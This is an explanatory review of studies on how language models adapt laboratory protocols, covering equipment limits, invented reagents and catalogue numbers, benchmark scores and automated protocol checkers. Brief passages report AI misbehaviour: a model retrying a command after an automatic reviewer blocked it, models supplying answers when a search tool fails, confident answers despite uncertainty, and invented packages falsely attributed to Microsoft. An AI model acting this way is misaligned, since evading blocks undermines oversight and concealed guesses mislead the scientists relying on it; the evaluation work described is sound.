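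For the last column, two language models graded whether the code performed the right actions, kept to the experiment's conditions and preserved its logic. Units without working code seem to have received zero. If so, the working code must have scored around 90, and writing commands that the machine would accept was harder than making it do the right experiment. None of this code ran on real samples.

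DeepSeek-V4-Pro gained 27 points on assignment and almost 34 on working code when it ran inside LabCompiler. The system converts the protocol into a list of standard actions, records which actions depend on others, and then compares them with what each device can do. Part of the gain comes from considering neighbouring steps together. On 50 of the protocols, assigning each action separately got 61.2% of units right, while grouping related actions first raised this to 72.9%. A device may be able to add a liquid but not shake the plate afterwards, so the best choice for one step depends on the next. The comparison comes from the team that built LabCompiler, but it suggests that a model's trouble with machines depends partly on how the information is presented.

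### Advice for a person at a bench

Neither study tested the more common situation, in which a scientist has a different rotor, incubator or plate reader and asks a model what to change. None of the benchmarks described so far scores these swaps separately.

Some of the robot errors wouldn't matter if a person ran the protocol. A scientist would open a closed lid before loading a plate, even if the protocol left out that step, and would see that the plate reader was already full. Errors about capacity are more likely to affect people too, because a machine's limits are harder to see. The device limits that Li and colleagues list show how an ordinary instruction can fail. The protocol steps below are invented.

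| Step in the protocol | Machine available | A workable change |
|---|---|---|
| Spin a plate at 4,000 rpm | Agilent centrifuge, up to 3,000 rpm | Spin for longer, after comparing the forces |
| Shake at 4°C | Hamilton heater shaker, 25 to 105°C | Use a shaker that cools, or one in a cold room |
| Read fluorescence in a 384-well plate | Byonoy reader, absorbance only, 96 wells | Use a colour-based test in a 96-well plate |
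| Wash each well with 80 µl | HydroFlex washer, 50 µl increments | Wash with 100 µl if the well has room |

If both rotors have the same radius, the spin in the first row would need to be about 1.8 times as long. The plate reader requires the largest change, because a colour-based test needs its own reagents, sample volumes and standards. If a model only wrote "read the plate on the Byonoy", the protocol would meet the user's constraint but be useless.

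In one respect, a chatbot would probably have a harder task than the models in these studies. The Argonne team gave its models a written description of every machine, but a scientist who types "we have a different plate reader" may not even give the model number, so the chatbot has to ask or guess. In other respects the task is easier, because a person can interpret a loosely worded instruction and doesn't need exact coordinates or code.

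*PRISM* also reports too few results to give reliable error rates for any model. It covers two workflows, with one result per model in each set-up, so several results could easily have been different in another run. GPT-5 produced the reference answer for the PCR plans, which a biologist then approved. This guaranteed GPT-5 a perfect score in one set-up and may have lowered other models' scores when they chose reasonable alternatives. The lid errors don't depend on that reference, because the simulation would have stopped those plans anyway.

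One result from Cell Painting resembles advice to a person. The protocol ended by storing a sealed plate at 4°C indefinitely, but the machine descriptions didn't specify that the incubator could run without a time limit. Five of the six models sealed the plate, left it out of the incubator and added a note for the researcher to arrange storage. GPT-5 put it in the incubator for 24 hours and added a note that the researcher could change the time. Both answers are acceptable because of the notes. Without its note, GPT-5's 24 hours would have looked like part of the protocol, and the researcher would have had no reason to question it.

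## Do models invent reagents, catalogue numbers and supplies?

Models very probably do invent them, but no published study seems to have measured how often they make up reagents, suppliers, catalogue numbers, antibody identifiers or chemical registry numbers, with or without web search. The closest measurement comes from medicine. In *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies*, Born, Kambhatla and colleagues (2026) asked three leading models to attach standard codes to phrases in hospital notes. When the models had no list to consult, 11% to 19% of the codes they gave did not exist.

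### Four kinds of invented availability

Suppose the laboratory that ran out of Taq asks a model for a complete plan to copy its fragment with Q5 and clone it. The advice in the table is made up, and "Q5 Tailing Buffer" does not exist.

| Advice | Problem | How to check | Cost of missing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Add NEB's Q5 Tailing Buffer" | The product doesn't exist | Search the maker's website | An hour or so, plus a new plan |
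| "Order Q5, catalogue number M0492" | The number belongs to another product | Compare the number, name and pack size with the maker's page | Several days if the wrong box arrives |
| "Take the Klenow exo⁻ from your freezer" | The product is real, but the laboratory may not have it | Look in the freezer or ask the user | An experiment that stops halfway |
| "Run a temperature gradient on your thermocycler" | The machine may not have that function | Read the manual or look through the menu | A minute, or a set of samples |

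Inventing a product is often the least damaging of these errors, because nobody can order something that doesn't exist. A wrong catalogue number can belong to a real product, which someone may then order and use. For example, NEB sells the Q5 enzyme as M0491, while M0492 is a ready-made mix at twice working strength that already contains the buffer and nucleotides. A 50 µl reaction needs 25 µl of that mix. Someone who added 0.5 µl, the right amount of the separate enzyme, would add only a fiftieth of the mix needed.

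The label would probably prevent that mistake. It might not help with an antibody, because one that binds the wrong protein looks like any other, and the error may show up only in the results.

Checking whether the laboratory has a product in stock requires an inventory list or a person who can open the freezer, because a catalogue doesn't contain that information.

*Dual-Agent Framework for Cross-Model Verified Translation of Natural-Language Protocols* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "execution hallucination" for commands that ignore a machine's specifications or operating rules. A robot may reject such a command, and then little is lost. Someone working at the bench may discover the problem only when the samples are ready, for example if the plate reader can't measure fluorescence.

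### Medical codes that don't exist

Born and colleagues tested models on SNOMED CT, a large official list of medical terms, each with a numerical code. Invented codes are easy to count because they are not on the list. In one version of the test, the team marked the exact phrases, so the models only had to supply the codes. The table gives the results in percent. The middle column is what remains after subtracting the other two.

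| Model | Right code | Real code, but the wrong one | Code that doesn't exist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.3 | 41.1 | 13.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 38.8 | 41.9 | 19.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 29.8 | 55.9 | 14.3 |

Real but wrong codes were two to four times as common as nonexistent ones. If the same is true of catalogue numbers, checking that a number exists would miss most of the errors.

The figures in the middle column are probably too high. The team works for Emtelligent, which sells a rival system, and used that system to help write the reference answers. It acknowledges that this biases the accuracy scores in the system's favour. Codes that were slightly too broad also counted as wrong. The last column is more reliable because it depends only on the official list. It includes retired codes and codes from other countries' editions, which resemble discontinued products and numbers from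 a foreign catalogue. A model may have seen those codes somewhere, but they are no more useful to the reader than invented ones.

The team also tried retrieval, giving the model five candidates for each phrase from a search of the official list. Nonexistent codes fell to zero for GPT-5.2 and to one for each Claude model. Retrieval did not clearly make the codes more accurate. Compared with a similar test without retrieval, one measure of GPT-5.2's agreement with the reference answers rose from 5% to 12%, while another fell from 55% to 19%.

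Web search might similarly make nearly all catalogue numbers real, though not all of them correct. It would probably work less well, because the web contains old product pages and resellers' listings as well as current catalogues.

Models occasionally invent identifiers even when they are given the right ones. *VERITYGATE* (2026) describes a test in which models wrote short explanations of structured data and cited the records they had used. GPT-4o-mini cited nonexistent records six times in 150 explanations, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so once in 150.

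Software can prevent invented names by rejecting any name that isn't on a list. In *Template-as-Ontology*, Chethan (2026) tested an open-weight model, Qwen3-32B, in simulated factories. Without the list, 43% of the model's requests to software tools contained made-up identifiers, such as a workstation that didn't exist. With the list, the rate was zero, as the design guaranteed, though the model could still pick the wrong workstation.

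### A parallel from software

Programmers install software packages by name from public registries, much as a laboratory orders from a catalogue. In *Refusing the Impossible*, Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026) gave 17 open-weight models 270 impossible requests, many naming a package that had never existed. When the package was supposedly for JavaScript, the models went along with the request 94% of the time. Even the five largest did so 87% of the time.

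These rates are far too high to apply to protocols, because the team put the false names into the requests. A scientist who has run out of Taq doesn't usually ask for a product that doesn't exist, though they might misremember a name or copy a discontinued product from an old paper. The team also wrote 91 similar requests that the models could fulfil. On those, the models invented something about 5% of the time, with individual models ranging from zero to 16%. These requests are closer to an ordinary question about a substitute, but they were still requests for code.

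The ways the models failed may carry over to laboratory protocols better than the rates do. The models usually noticed a misspelled name but accepted a plausible one. They also invented more often when the request sounded routine. They did so 64% of the time when the user wanted an example for internal documents, compared with 43% when the user was learning the language. Requests to adapt a protocol usually sound routine too.

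Two-thirds of the inventions came with no warning, and some included convincing details. One model attributed a nonexistent package to Microsoft, which gave the reader a reason not to check. A well-known supplier's name in a materials list could have the same effect. Another model recommended a package for reading oscilloscope files, but the name it gave belongs to an unrelated package. A reader who installed it would get the wrong product, as would someone who ordered M0492 by mistake.

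Experts may be no less likely than other people to be fooled, according to a Fortune (2026) article about invented references in biomedical papers.

### Why the numbers are hard to get right

A model can often infer a protocol step from general knowledge, but it can't infer a catalogue number, such as M0491 for the enzyme Q5, in the same way. The number has to come from the model's training data or a lookup.

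*From Memorization to Generalization* (Pericharla, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi, 2025) compared identifiers that carry meaning with ones that don't. Gene symbols usually resemble the name of the gene or its protein, as TP53 resembles "tumor protein p53". Codes in the Human Phenotype Ontology, a list of signs of disease, are arbitrary, such as HP:0001337 for tremor. GPT-4o gave the right gene symbol for 95.3% of proteins but the right code for 8.8% of the disease signs. GPT-4o is old, but Born and colleagues' results show that newer models still struggle with arbitrary codes.

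Models are better at recalling codes they have seen often. GPT-4o did better, at 35.6%, on Gene Ontology codes, which are just as arbitrary but more common in scientific papers. *Predicting Failures of LLMs to Link Biomedical Ontology Terms to Identifiers* (2025) also found that models were more likely to recall a code correctly if it appeared often in the literature.

Born and colleagues found almost no link between how common a medical concept was and how often models invented a code for it. The two results are compatible if the rate of invention depends on how often the code itself appears in print, since hospital notes can mention a condition thousands of times without its code. A model's training data may likewise include many papers that mention Taq but few that give its catalogue number.

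The written record is particularly incomplete for antibodies. *The Antibody Registry* reports that about half of researchers don't give enough information to identify the antibody they used. *Improving transparency and scientific rigor in academic publishing* lists misreported catalogue numbers and discontinued products among the reasons that readers can't obtain a material. A model could therefore reproduce a published number exactly and still mislead the user.

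Catalogues also change after a model's training ends. *The Resource Identification Initiative* explains that catalogue numbers don't reliably identify an antibody, because suppliers buy, sell and redistribute each other's products. The initiative therefore created the research resource identifier, or RRID. A public registry assigns one to each antibody and, according to *Antibody Watch*, never deletes the record, even after the product leaves the catalogue. Looking up an RRID can show that an antibody existed, but not that anyone still sells it. *Antibody characterization is critical to enhance reproducibility in biomedical research* points out that different batches share an RRID even when they behave differently.

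Chemicals also have registry numbers, called CAS numbers. These contain no information about a substance's structure, so a model can't derive the number for magnesium chloride hexahydrate from the number for the anhydrous salt. *CAS Common Chemistry in 2021*, which describes a free official database, warns that numbers from other sources may not match the substance.

Models may not notice when a chemical's name and structure don't match. In *Same molecule, Different Knowledge*, Saadi and Wang (2026) gave models a written code for a molecule's structure together with a drug name and asked whether the two matched. When the name belonged to a similar molecule, the models rejected it only 17.5% to 43.1% of the time. The models were all fairly small, open-weight and several generations behind the current best, so the leading models may do better.

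The format of a protocol may add to the problem, because journals usually ask for a supplier and catalogue number for each material, and a model that has read many methods sections may treat the number as something every entry needs. Nobody appears to have tested this by asking for the same protocol with and without a column for catalogue numbers. Niimi's experiment provides some indirect support, since the demand for a complete list probably encouraged the invention of papers.

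### What Thoth's training data rewards

Sun and colleagues trained Thoth, a model that writes protocols, in a way that encourages exact details but still leaves room for invented ones. A language model wrote the training questions and answers from published protocols. For fact-lookup questions, its instructions require exact values that can go straight into a protocol, including catalogue numbers. The instructions also require a source and include a statement that the exercise should penalise guesswork.

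The numbers should therefore come from the published protocols, and the extraction instructions forbid adding anything the text doesn't contain. This protects against invented numbers, but not against numbers that were wrong or out of date in the original.

A second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then reviewed the answers. Its instructions were to look for invented facts, but also to approve an answer unless it found a severe and unambiguous error, such as one almost certain to ruin the experiment. A wrong catalogue number could easily pass, and the instructions don't mention checking a supplier's catalogue. Doctoral students also inspected the data and may have caught some of these errors.

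Some training questions say that a reagent or machine is missing and ask for an alternative. If the answer depends on another item being available, such as a spectrophotometer, the model has to state that assumption in the reasoning before the protocol. The numbered steps are not allowed to add information, and the closing note is for safety, so a scientist who reads only the protocol could miss the assumption.

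Each question must also contain all the information needed to answer it. This makes answers easier to mark, but it means the questions don't train Thoth to identify missing information and request it.

The scoring used to train Thoth slightly favours a guess over a blank. If the reference answer gives details for a step, such as an amount or temperature, an answer that omits them all earns nothing for that part, while a guess that shares some of the wording can earn partial credit. Adding a detail where the reference has none also earns nothing, which discourages needless detail. This does not show that Thoth invents catalogue numbers, and other companies may train their models quite differently.

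### When to ask and when to state an assumption

*From Prompts to Protocols*, the May 2026 study, provides the best laboratory evidence on whether models ask the scientist questions. Its AI agent made errors mainly because it assumed things instead of asking. The agent had a full list of the laboratory's machines, and the software rejected any protocol that named a machine not on the list. In one task, the list included several irrelevant machines, such as a centrifuge and a pH meter, and the agent ignored them in all ten attempts.

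The list didn't include the scientist's goals. When the team asked for a plan to optimise a crystallisation, the agent's plan was meant only to increase the yield. The laboratory's own plan was also meant to improve purity and remove impurities. When the agent had a tool for sending questions to the scientist, it identified that the request didn't specify the goals and asked about them first.

The paper gives examples of these errors but doesn't count them. It reports a success rate for 65 trials, of which only two failed, one because a line of code was missing and the other because the agent didn't fetch a beaker. Neither was clearly a case of failing to ask, so the claim about the main source of errors is based on the team's judgement.

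A model can't ask about everything. In principle, a question is worth asking when

chance that the assumption is wrong × cost of being wrong > cost of asking

Suppose a question takes the user two minutes and a wrong assumption wastes an eight-hour day. Asking saves time on average if the chance that the assumption is wrong is above 2/480, or about 0.4%, which would justify a question about nearly every item in the protocol. But if the model states its assumption clearly and the user catches nine out of ten wrong ones before starting, the threshold rises to about 4%. These figures are illustrative, but they show why stating assumptions clearly can replace many questions.

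For the laboratory without Taq, it's worth asking whether it has Klenow exo⁻ or a blunt-end plasmid, because the answer determines which of two quite different protocols to follow. The model doesn't need to ask about the concentration of the magnesium stock, because it can write "1.5 µl, assuming a 50 mM stock; use 3 µl if yours is 25 mM", and the user can check the label while setting up the reaction. If the user can't reply, as in the single-turn BenchBench-Protocol test, the model can write out both cloning routes and say what each requires.

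The user probably doesn't know the catalogue number, so a model that can't look it up should give the maker and the product name and leave the number out.

A stated assumption helps only if somebody reads it before the protocol runs. In *From Prompts to Protocols*, the agent couldn't run anything without the scientist's approval, so the scientist had a chance to object. If a robot starts as soon as the protocol is ready, a note about the missing Klenow exo⁻ comes too late, so the model has to check with the scientist before finishing the protocol.

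## Which of these failures have shrunk in newer reasoning models?

Newer models are much better at following a simple rule that the user states explicitly. Researchers asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to arrange the deck of a pipetting robot 50 times, and it broke the one placement rule in 24 of its layouts. GPT-5.4, from 2026, never broke it. Most of the evidence on the other failures is indirect, and the evidence on whether newer models invent supplies less often is mixed.

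### What counts as a decline

To show that a failure has declined, a study has to give older and newer models the same questions, tools and amount of thinking, and grade their answers the same way. Few tests of laboratory protocols do this, and a change of format can affect results more than a year of progress in the models.

Comparing ProtocolQA scores from different versions of the test can be misleading. The original version, part of the 2024 biology benchmark LAB-Bench, asks multiple-choice questions about how to fix a faulty protocol. Anthropic's *Claude for Life Sciences* reports that Claude Sonnet 4 scored 74% on it and its successor, Sonnet 4.5, scored 83%, against a human baseline of 79%. OpenAI changed 108 of the questions to short-answer format, and GPT-6 Sol scored 44.4% on that version, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026).

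The change from multiple-choice to short-answer questions explains why these scores halved in about a year better than a loss of skill does. People also do worse without the options. Among 19 scientists with PhDs who took the short-answer version, the 80th-percentile score was 54%.

Two teams can get different results for the same model on the same kind of task. *BioProBench* (Liu, Lv and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could tell if part of a protocol contained an error. GPT-4o had an F1 score of 50, a measure that rises when a model finds more errors and falls when it raises more false alarms. When Sun and colleagues ran the BioProBench task, GPT-4o scored 37 and GPT-5 scored 60. GPT-5's lead is 23 points if both scores come from Sun and colleagues, but only 10 if GPT-4o's score comes from *BioProBench*.

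Training on similar material can also raise a score. Thoth, a model that Sun and colleagues trained to write protocols, scored 17 points higher than GPT-5 at error correction on BioProBench. But BioProBench overlaps with the protocol collection that Thoth's training drew on, and the team warns that some of the answers may have been in the training data. Web search causes a similar problem when a question uses a published protocol, because a model may find the original online and compare it with the version in the question.

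Changing the grader also shifts scores, by an average of 5.7 points on BenchBench-Protocol. The effect of refusals is harder to notice. OpenAI uses its protocol tests to judge whether a model could help someone do dangerous biology, so it also calculates a cautious upper limit on the score by counting every refusal as correct. GPT-6 Astra refused more often than earlier models on some of these tests, so some of its adjusted scores jumped. OpenAI attributes most of the increase to safety training, not to greater skill in biology.

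### One rule on a robot's deck

The deck-layout test avoids most of these problems. The robot, an OT-2, has a deck of three columns and four rows, with 11 usable positions and a waste bin in the last corner. The experiment mixed two colours of water, each in its own plate, and the instructions prohibited placing the two plates next to each other, even diagonally. Both models received the same equipment list and instructions. Fixed checks scored each layout, so no model grader could favour one style of answer.

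GPT-4o's success rate of 52% is about what random placement would achieve, since 29 of the 55 ways to choose two of the 11 positions (about 53%) keep the plates apart, as the rule requires. GPT-5.4 succeeded in all 50 runs. Its true failure rate could still be as high as about 6%, but the gap between the two models is too large to be due to chance.

The researchers also tried software that takes a list of containers from the model and works out the positions itself. GPT-4o's success rate rose to 68%, and all the remaining failures happened because the software couldn't read the model's list. GPT-5.4 already succeeded every time, but the software reduced the number of different layouts from 11 to two.

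The test is still only one task repeated 50 times. It also has no well-known standard layout that a model might follow instead of the rule. A scientist who has run out of Taq, by contrast, needs the model to depart from a protocol that probably appeared thousands of times in its training data. And because GPT-5.4 is both newer than GPT-4o and able to think at length, the result can't show which of these explains the difference in results.

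### Finding mistakes in other people's protocols

Most of the older protocol tests measure whether a model can find a mistake inserted into a protocol. Sivakumar and colleagues point this out about ProtocolQA, BioLP-bench and OpenAI's TroubleshootingBench. None of the three requires the model to make a substitution, so a better score is only indirect evidence of better adaptation.

*LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026) replaced ProtocolQA with ProtocolQA2, a harder test of 125 questions. The protocols are longer, some have never been published, and the model has to name the error in its own words, sometimes after finding it in a PDF. Across the task types that LAB-Bench and LABBench2 share, the same models scored 26 to 46 points lower on the new versions.

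The table gives percentage scores from *ProtocolQA2*, a leaderboard kept by Edison Scientific, which led the work on LABBench2. The table includes only complete runs, all from January to March 2026.

| Model | No tools | Tools and high reasoning effort |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 32.8 | 51.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 53.6 | 58.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 36.0 | 41.6 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 47.2 | 50.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 53.6 | 61.6 |

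Opus 4.5 and 4.6 are successive versions of one model, and Edison Scientific tested both in the same week. Without tools, the newer version solved 26 more of the 125 questions, too large a difference to attribute to chance. With web search, code and more thinking, its lead shrank to nine questions, which could be chance. The older version could get much of the same improvement from tools and more thinking. The leaderboard results can't show which of these helped, because both were added at once.

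The leaderboard also lists retries in which Opus 4.5 scored 48.4% without tools and 31.4% with them, which seems to contradict these figures. The retries probably covered only some of the questions, because neither percentage matches a whole number of correct answers out of 125.

The test appears to give similar results when others run it. A June 2026 rerun in Inspect Evals' *LABBench2*, part of a public collection of AI tests, gave GPT-5.2 a score of 44.7%, close to the 41.6% in the table. The rerun used different software to run the model and left two answers unscored. With 125 questions, each score has a margin of error of about nine points, so a difference of a few points between models is weak evidence that one is better.

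Later Claude models show less progress at finding and fixing errors. In Anthropic's test of this skill on molecular biology protocols, with web search allowed, Opus 4.8 scored 59.6%, Opus 5 scored 61.1% and Sonnet 5 scored 62.3%. The gain was larger on the test of extending a published protocol in new directions, where Opus 4.8 scored 62.3% and Opus 5 scored 78.4%.

The second test is closer to substitution, because extending a protocol means deliberately changing part of it while keeping the rest consistent. But Benchling created the test, and some of the 16-point gain could come from training on similar tasks, as could some of Opus 5's lead on BenchBench-Protocol.

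### The GPT-6 models

OpenAI's September 2026 results include TroubleshootingBench, which is harder to solve from memory than ProtocolQA. Scientists wrote down 52 protocols they had used themselves that were not available online. If a protocol came from a publication, they had to alter several steps. They wrote three questions for each protocol, describing a realistic mistake and the failed result.

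The table gives scores in percent. The figures in brackets count GPT-6 Astra's refusals as correct answers. The last column is the 80th-percentile score among experts who took the same test.

| Test | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA, short answers | 41.4 (45.4) | 44.4 | 34.9 | 54 |
| TroubleshootingBench | 48.4 (63.5) | 45.3 | 38.6 | 36.4 |

All three models did better than most of the experts on the unpublished protocols but worse than the top experts on the published ones. If the models relied mainly on memory, one would expect the opposite. The expert scores may partly explain this result, because only 12 experts took TroubleshootingBench, and they had to work out what had gone wrong in someone else's procedure, involving details that scientists seldom write down.

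These results don't establish that scores rise steadily from one generation to the next. GPT-6 Luna scored lower on both tests than GPT-5.6 Sol, from the previous generation. GPT-6 Astra is the strongest of the three GPT-6 models, but its lead over GPT-6 Sol on TroubleshootingBench is within the margin of error. Astra also refused some questions, so its true score could lie anywhere between the two figures in the table, depending on how many of those questions it could have answered.

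OpenAI thinks TroubleshootingBench may be close to saturation, the point at which better models no longer get distinguishably higher scores, and is considering retiring it. Saturation would be odd when the best score is 48%, unless refusals or flawed questions account for many of the missing points. OpenAI also treats the scores as a lower bound on what the models can do, since better prompts, other tools or longer runs might raise them.

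### Newer models or more thinking?

Scientists can choose how long a model thinks, so it is useful to know how much of the improvement comes from thinking. BioProBench is the best source on this, but it is out of date. The version for ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, still tests ten models, the newest of which dates from early 2025.

Sun and colleagues tested GPT-4o and two versions of GPT-5 on three BioProBench tasks. GPT-5 Chat answers directly, while the full GPT-5 reasons before answering. Scores are in percent.

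| Task | GPT-4o | GPT-5 Chat | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions about a protocol | 60.8 | 60.8 | 70.6 |
| Judging whether a passage contains an error | 59.3 | 60.3 | 67.7 |
| Putting all the steps in the right order | 41.9 | 45.7 | 48.9 |

GPT-5 Chat, which answers directly, hardly improved on GPT-4o. Nearly all the gain on the first two tasks came from GPT-5, which reasons before answering. The comparison is imperfect because the two GPT-5 models may differ in other ways.

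Results on LAB-Bench from August 2025 fit the same pattern. Wizwand's *Biology Laboratory Reasoning on LabBench*, a page on a site that collects benchmark scores, lists GPT-5 at 66.6% with low reasoning effort and 74.4% with high effort. The older o3 scored 70.5% and 74.2%. GPT-5 was about four points worse than o3 at low effort and matched it only at high effort. The other models on the list gained between two and four points from high effort. LAB-Bench covers many kinds of biology work, so these figures may not hold for protocols alone.

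More reasoning can also lead a model to flag more sound passages as wrong. On the BioProBench error task, DeepSeek-V3 found 27% of the errors and wrongly flagged about 10% of the sound passages. DeepSeek-R1, which has extra training in long reasoning, found 66% of the errors but wrongly flagged about 40% of the sound passages. These false-alarm rates are calculated from the published scores, which imply that about half of the passages contained an error.

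Asking for written reasoning had a similar effect on QwQ-32B, a smaller reasoning model. The model found 89% of the errors instead of 54%, but its false alarm rate rose from about 28% to 61%. F1 rose from 59 to 71, which Liu and colleagues describe as a significant boost, but accuracy rose by only about one point. A scientist who asked the model to check an adapted protocol would have to sort the real errors from many false alarms.

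GPT-5 seems to have avoided the worst of this. If half of the passages in Sun and colleagues' version also contained errors, GPT-5 found about 48% of them, twice as many as GPT-4o, and wrongly flagged only about 12% of the sound passages. So at least some newer reasoning models have become better at judging protocols, not just more likely to object.

When Liu and colleagues told models to reason step by step before writing a protocol, however, most did worse. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, included 39% of the necessary steps instead of 43%. Showing a model one worked example made the decline smaller. These models are old, and current reasoning models have had far more training in how to reason.

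Thinking affects reversion just as inconsistently. It lowered several models' scores on ReasoningTrap but made two later models much better at following Niimi's explicit rule.

Further training can sometimes replace extra reasoning. OpenAI trained GPT-5.5 further to make a biology model, and *GPT-Rosalind-5.5* reports that this model beat ordinary GPT-5.5 on tests that include help with laboratory protocols, often while writing fewer tokens. With its GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI began to publish scores as a curve across levels of reasoning effort. If other developers published such curves for protocol tests, readers could compare two generations of models at equal effort.

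### Has each failure declined?

None of the comparisons counts the four failures separately in adapted protocols, so every verdict in the table depends on a related task.

| Failure | Has it declined? | Closest comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Reversion | Likely | GPT-4o broke a stated placement rule in 24 of 50 layouts, GPT-5.4 in none |
| Propagation failure | Likely, by an unknown amount | Opus 5 beat Opus 4.8 by 16 points at extending protocols but by 1.5 at fixing them |
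| Equipment errors | Shown for one robot layout, otherwise unmeasured | The same 50 layouts |
| Invented availability | Unmeasured, with mixed signs | Opus 5 invents facts slightly more often than Opus 4.8, but GPT-6 Sol conceals uncertainty less often than GPT-5.6 Sol |

The newest evidence on reversion comes from programming. OpenAI compared how GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol behaved on the same 50,000 or so tasks from its staff's coding work. The share of tasks with a minor problem fell from 19.7% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 14.8% with GPT-6 Sol, and ignoring instructions was among the problems that declined most.

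Another of OpenAI's tests is more like the missing bottle of Taq, because an automatic reviewer blocks a command and the model has to find another way or stop. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the block in 7.3% of runs, nearly always by sending much the same command again, and GPT-6 Sol never did. This is encouraging, but a blocked command is harder to overlook than a missing reagent, which a model can easily forget by the time it writes step 12.

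The riddle experiments are a reason for caution, because Claude Opus 4.6, a model from 2026, still solved only about a third of the altered riddles with thinking off. Reversion to the standard protocol has probably declined most when the constraint is explicit and easy to check, and least when the standard protocol is almost right.

Propagation failure has probably declined too, since Opus 5 is much better than its predecessor at extending protocols, and an adapted protocol can't be consistent if later steps keep their old values. The leading models also make few arithmetic mistakes now, so they are less likely to get a later volume wrong for that reason. But Opus 5 improved very little at fixing errors, and Li and colleagues' repair scores cover only mid-2026, so they don't measure change over time. A model could have become much better at recalculating volumes while still forgetting to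 add a buffer exchange, and neither of Anthropic's scores would show it.

Equipment errors have the least evidence of change over time. GPT-5 produced faultless robot commands in *PRISM*, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 63% at choosing the right machine or person, but the tests were very different, so these results don't mean that OpenAI's models got worse. Measuring a trend would require running the *PRISM* workflows again on current models, which nobody appears to have done.

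The evidence conflicts on whether newer models invent availability less often. Anthropic found that Opus 5 makes up factual claims slightly more often than Opus 4.8, even though it is more accurate overall. This can happen if Opus 5 declines to answer less often, and so gives more right answers and more wrong ones. Anthropic also found a surprising number of cases in which Opus 5 gave confident answers despite being uncertain. In a materials list, that could produce a catalogue number with no warning that it is a guess.

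By contrast, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol failed one of its deception tests nearly 16 times as often as GPT-6 Sol did. The test gives the model a search tool that doesn't work. A model that looks up a catalogue number and gets no result is in much the same position, since it can admit that the search failed or supply a number anyway. OpenAI designed the test to provoke dishonest answers, so the ratio doesn't apply to ordinary requests.

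Access to a working search tool probably matters more for catalogue numbers than the model's age, judging by how much retrieval reduced nonexistent codes in Born and colleagues' test.

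## Can these failures be caught before they ruin an experiment?

Many of these failures can be caught, but the available checks are much better at catching a missing reagent or an impossible setting than a wrong choice of chemistry. When OpenAI's GPT-5 designed experiments for a robotic laboratory in Boston, software rejected any plate that the laboratory couldn't run. The team later found fundamental flaws in only two of the 480 plates that were run. But the task was narrow, and people did much of the work. Checks that have to judge the biology make many more mistakes.

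The table shows how the main kinds of check would apply in a laboratory that has run out of Taq and is using Q5 instead. The faulty instructions are invented.

| Faulty instruction | Simplest check that should catch it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Add 0.25 µl of Taq" | Inventory list | The laboratory has none |
| "Spin at 15,500 rpm" | Table of machine limits | The centrifuge stops at 14,000 rpm |
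| "Load the plate", with the lid closed | Simulation | The plate would hit the lid |
| "Prepare 8 tubes", then "fill all 12 tubes" | Repair loop | Two steps contradict each other |
| "Extend for three minutes" with Q5 | Trained checker, or a rule written for PCR | The check needs to know how fast Q5 works |
| "Use this other polymerase", which can't copy the template | Test reaction | Nobody may know in advance |

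### A checker trained on faulty protocols

A trained checker is a model that has learned from labelled examples to tell faulty steps from sound ones. Shao, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *BioPRM*, built one from a small open-weight model and about 22,400 short protocols. Roughly half were sound, and most of the others contained a single error that a language model had introduced into a sound protocol.

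BioPRM takes the user's request and the complete protocol, scores each step for how likely it is to be wrong, and gives the whole protocol a separate score. In the last stage of training, the team used pairs of protocols that differed in one detail, so that it learned to score the altered step as worse than the original.

The team tested BioPRM on 2,649 other protocols and gave the same task to general-purpose models. The table shows results as percentages, including those for GPT-6 Luna and Qwen3.8-flash-next, an open-weight Chinese model.

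| | BioPRM | GPT-6 Luna | Qwen3.8-flash-next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty steps found | 70.3 | 56.6 | 50.6 |
| Flagged steps that were really faulty | 85.0 | 41.3 | 67.2 |
| Faulty protocols found | 79.6 | 75.2 | 50.6 |
| Sound protocols wrongly flagged | 9.4 | 42.8 | 9.5 |

GPT-6 Luna found nearly as many faulty protocols as BioPRM did, but only by raising far more false alarms. The difference would matter even more in ordinary use, where most protocols are probably sound. If 100 of 1,000 adapted protocols contained an error, then at the rates in the table BioPRM would flag about 80 of the faulty protocols and 84 of the sound ones, so roughly half of its warnings would be correct. GPT-6 Luna would flag about 75 faulty protocols and 385 sound ones, so most scientists would soon stop reading its warnings.

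However, the comparison favours BioPRM. The errors it was trained on and the errors it was tested on came from the same process, so it may have learned to recognise how a language model alters a protocol as well as the biology. The general models had no such training, and the team told them to reply with a single digit and no explanation. GPT-6 Luna is also not the strongest GPT-6 model.

The general models' scores also leave out replies in the wrong format. The published figures imply that 43% of the protocols counted in GPT-6 Luna's score contained an error, compared with 49% in the full test, so the two models weren't scored on exactly the same protocols.

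BioPRM was weakest on the errors most like a propagation failure. Shao and colleagues label an error "state" when a step relies on something that an earlier step hasn't provided or that is no longer available. BioPRM found and correctly labelled only 49% of these errors, though it may have flagged some of the rest under another label. The low score could be partly because the training set contained about 1,100 state errors, compared with nearly 4,900 wrong values, such as temperatures and times.

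A real substitution would also be harder than the test. The test protocols had at most seven steps, and only 32 of the 2,649 contained more than one error, whereas an incomplete switch from Taq to Q5 can leave the buffer, annealing temperature and extension time all wrong. The team did not check whether the source protocols overlapped with the data used earlier to train the underlying model to write protocols, so the model may already have seen some of the correct versions. The results justify using BioPRM to support expert review, as the team proposes, but not to replace it.

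### Repairing a protocol and checking the repair

A warning still leaves someone to correct the protocol. The LabCompiler system, which Li and colleagues built, attempts the correction as well, by repeating a cycle:

1. A language model looks for suspicious passages and identifies the likely error.
2. It proposes the smallest change that would fix the error.
3. The system compares the new version with the original, to confirm that the error has gone and that valid steps, materials and amounts are still there.
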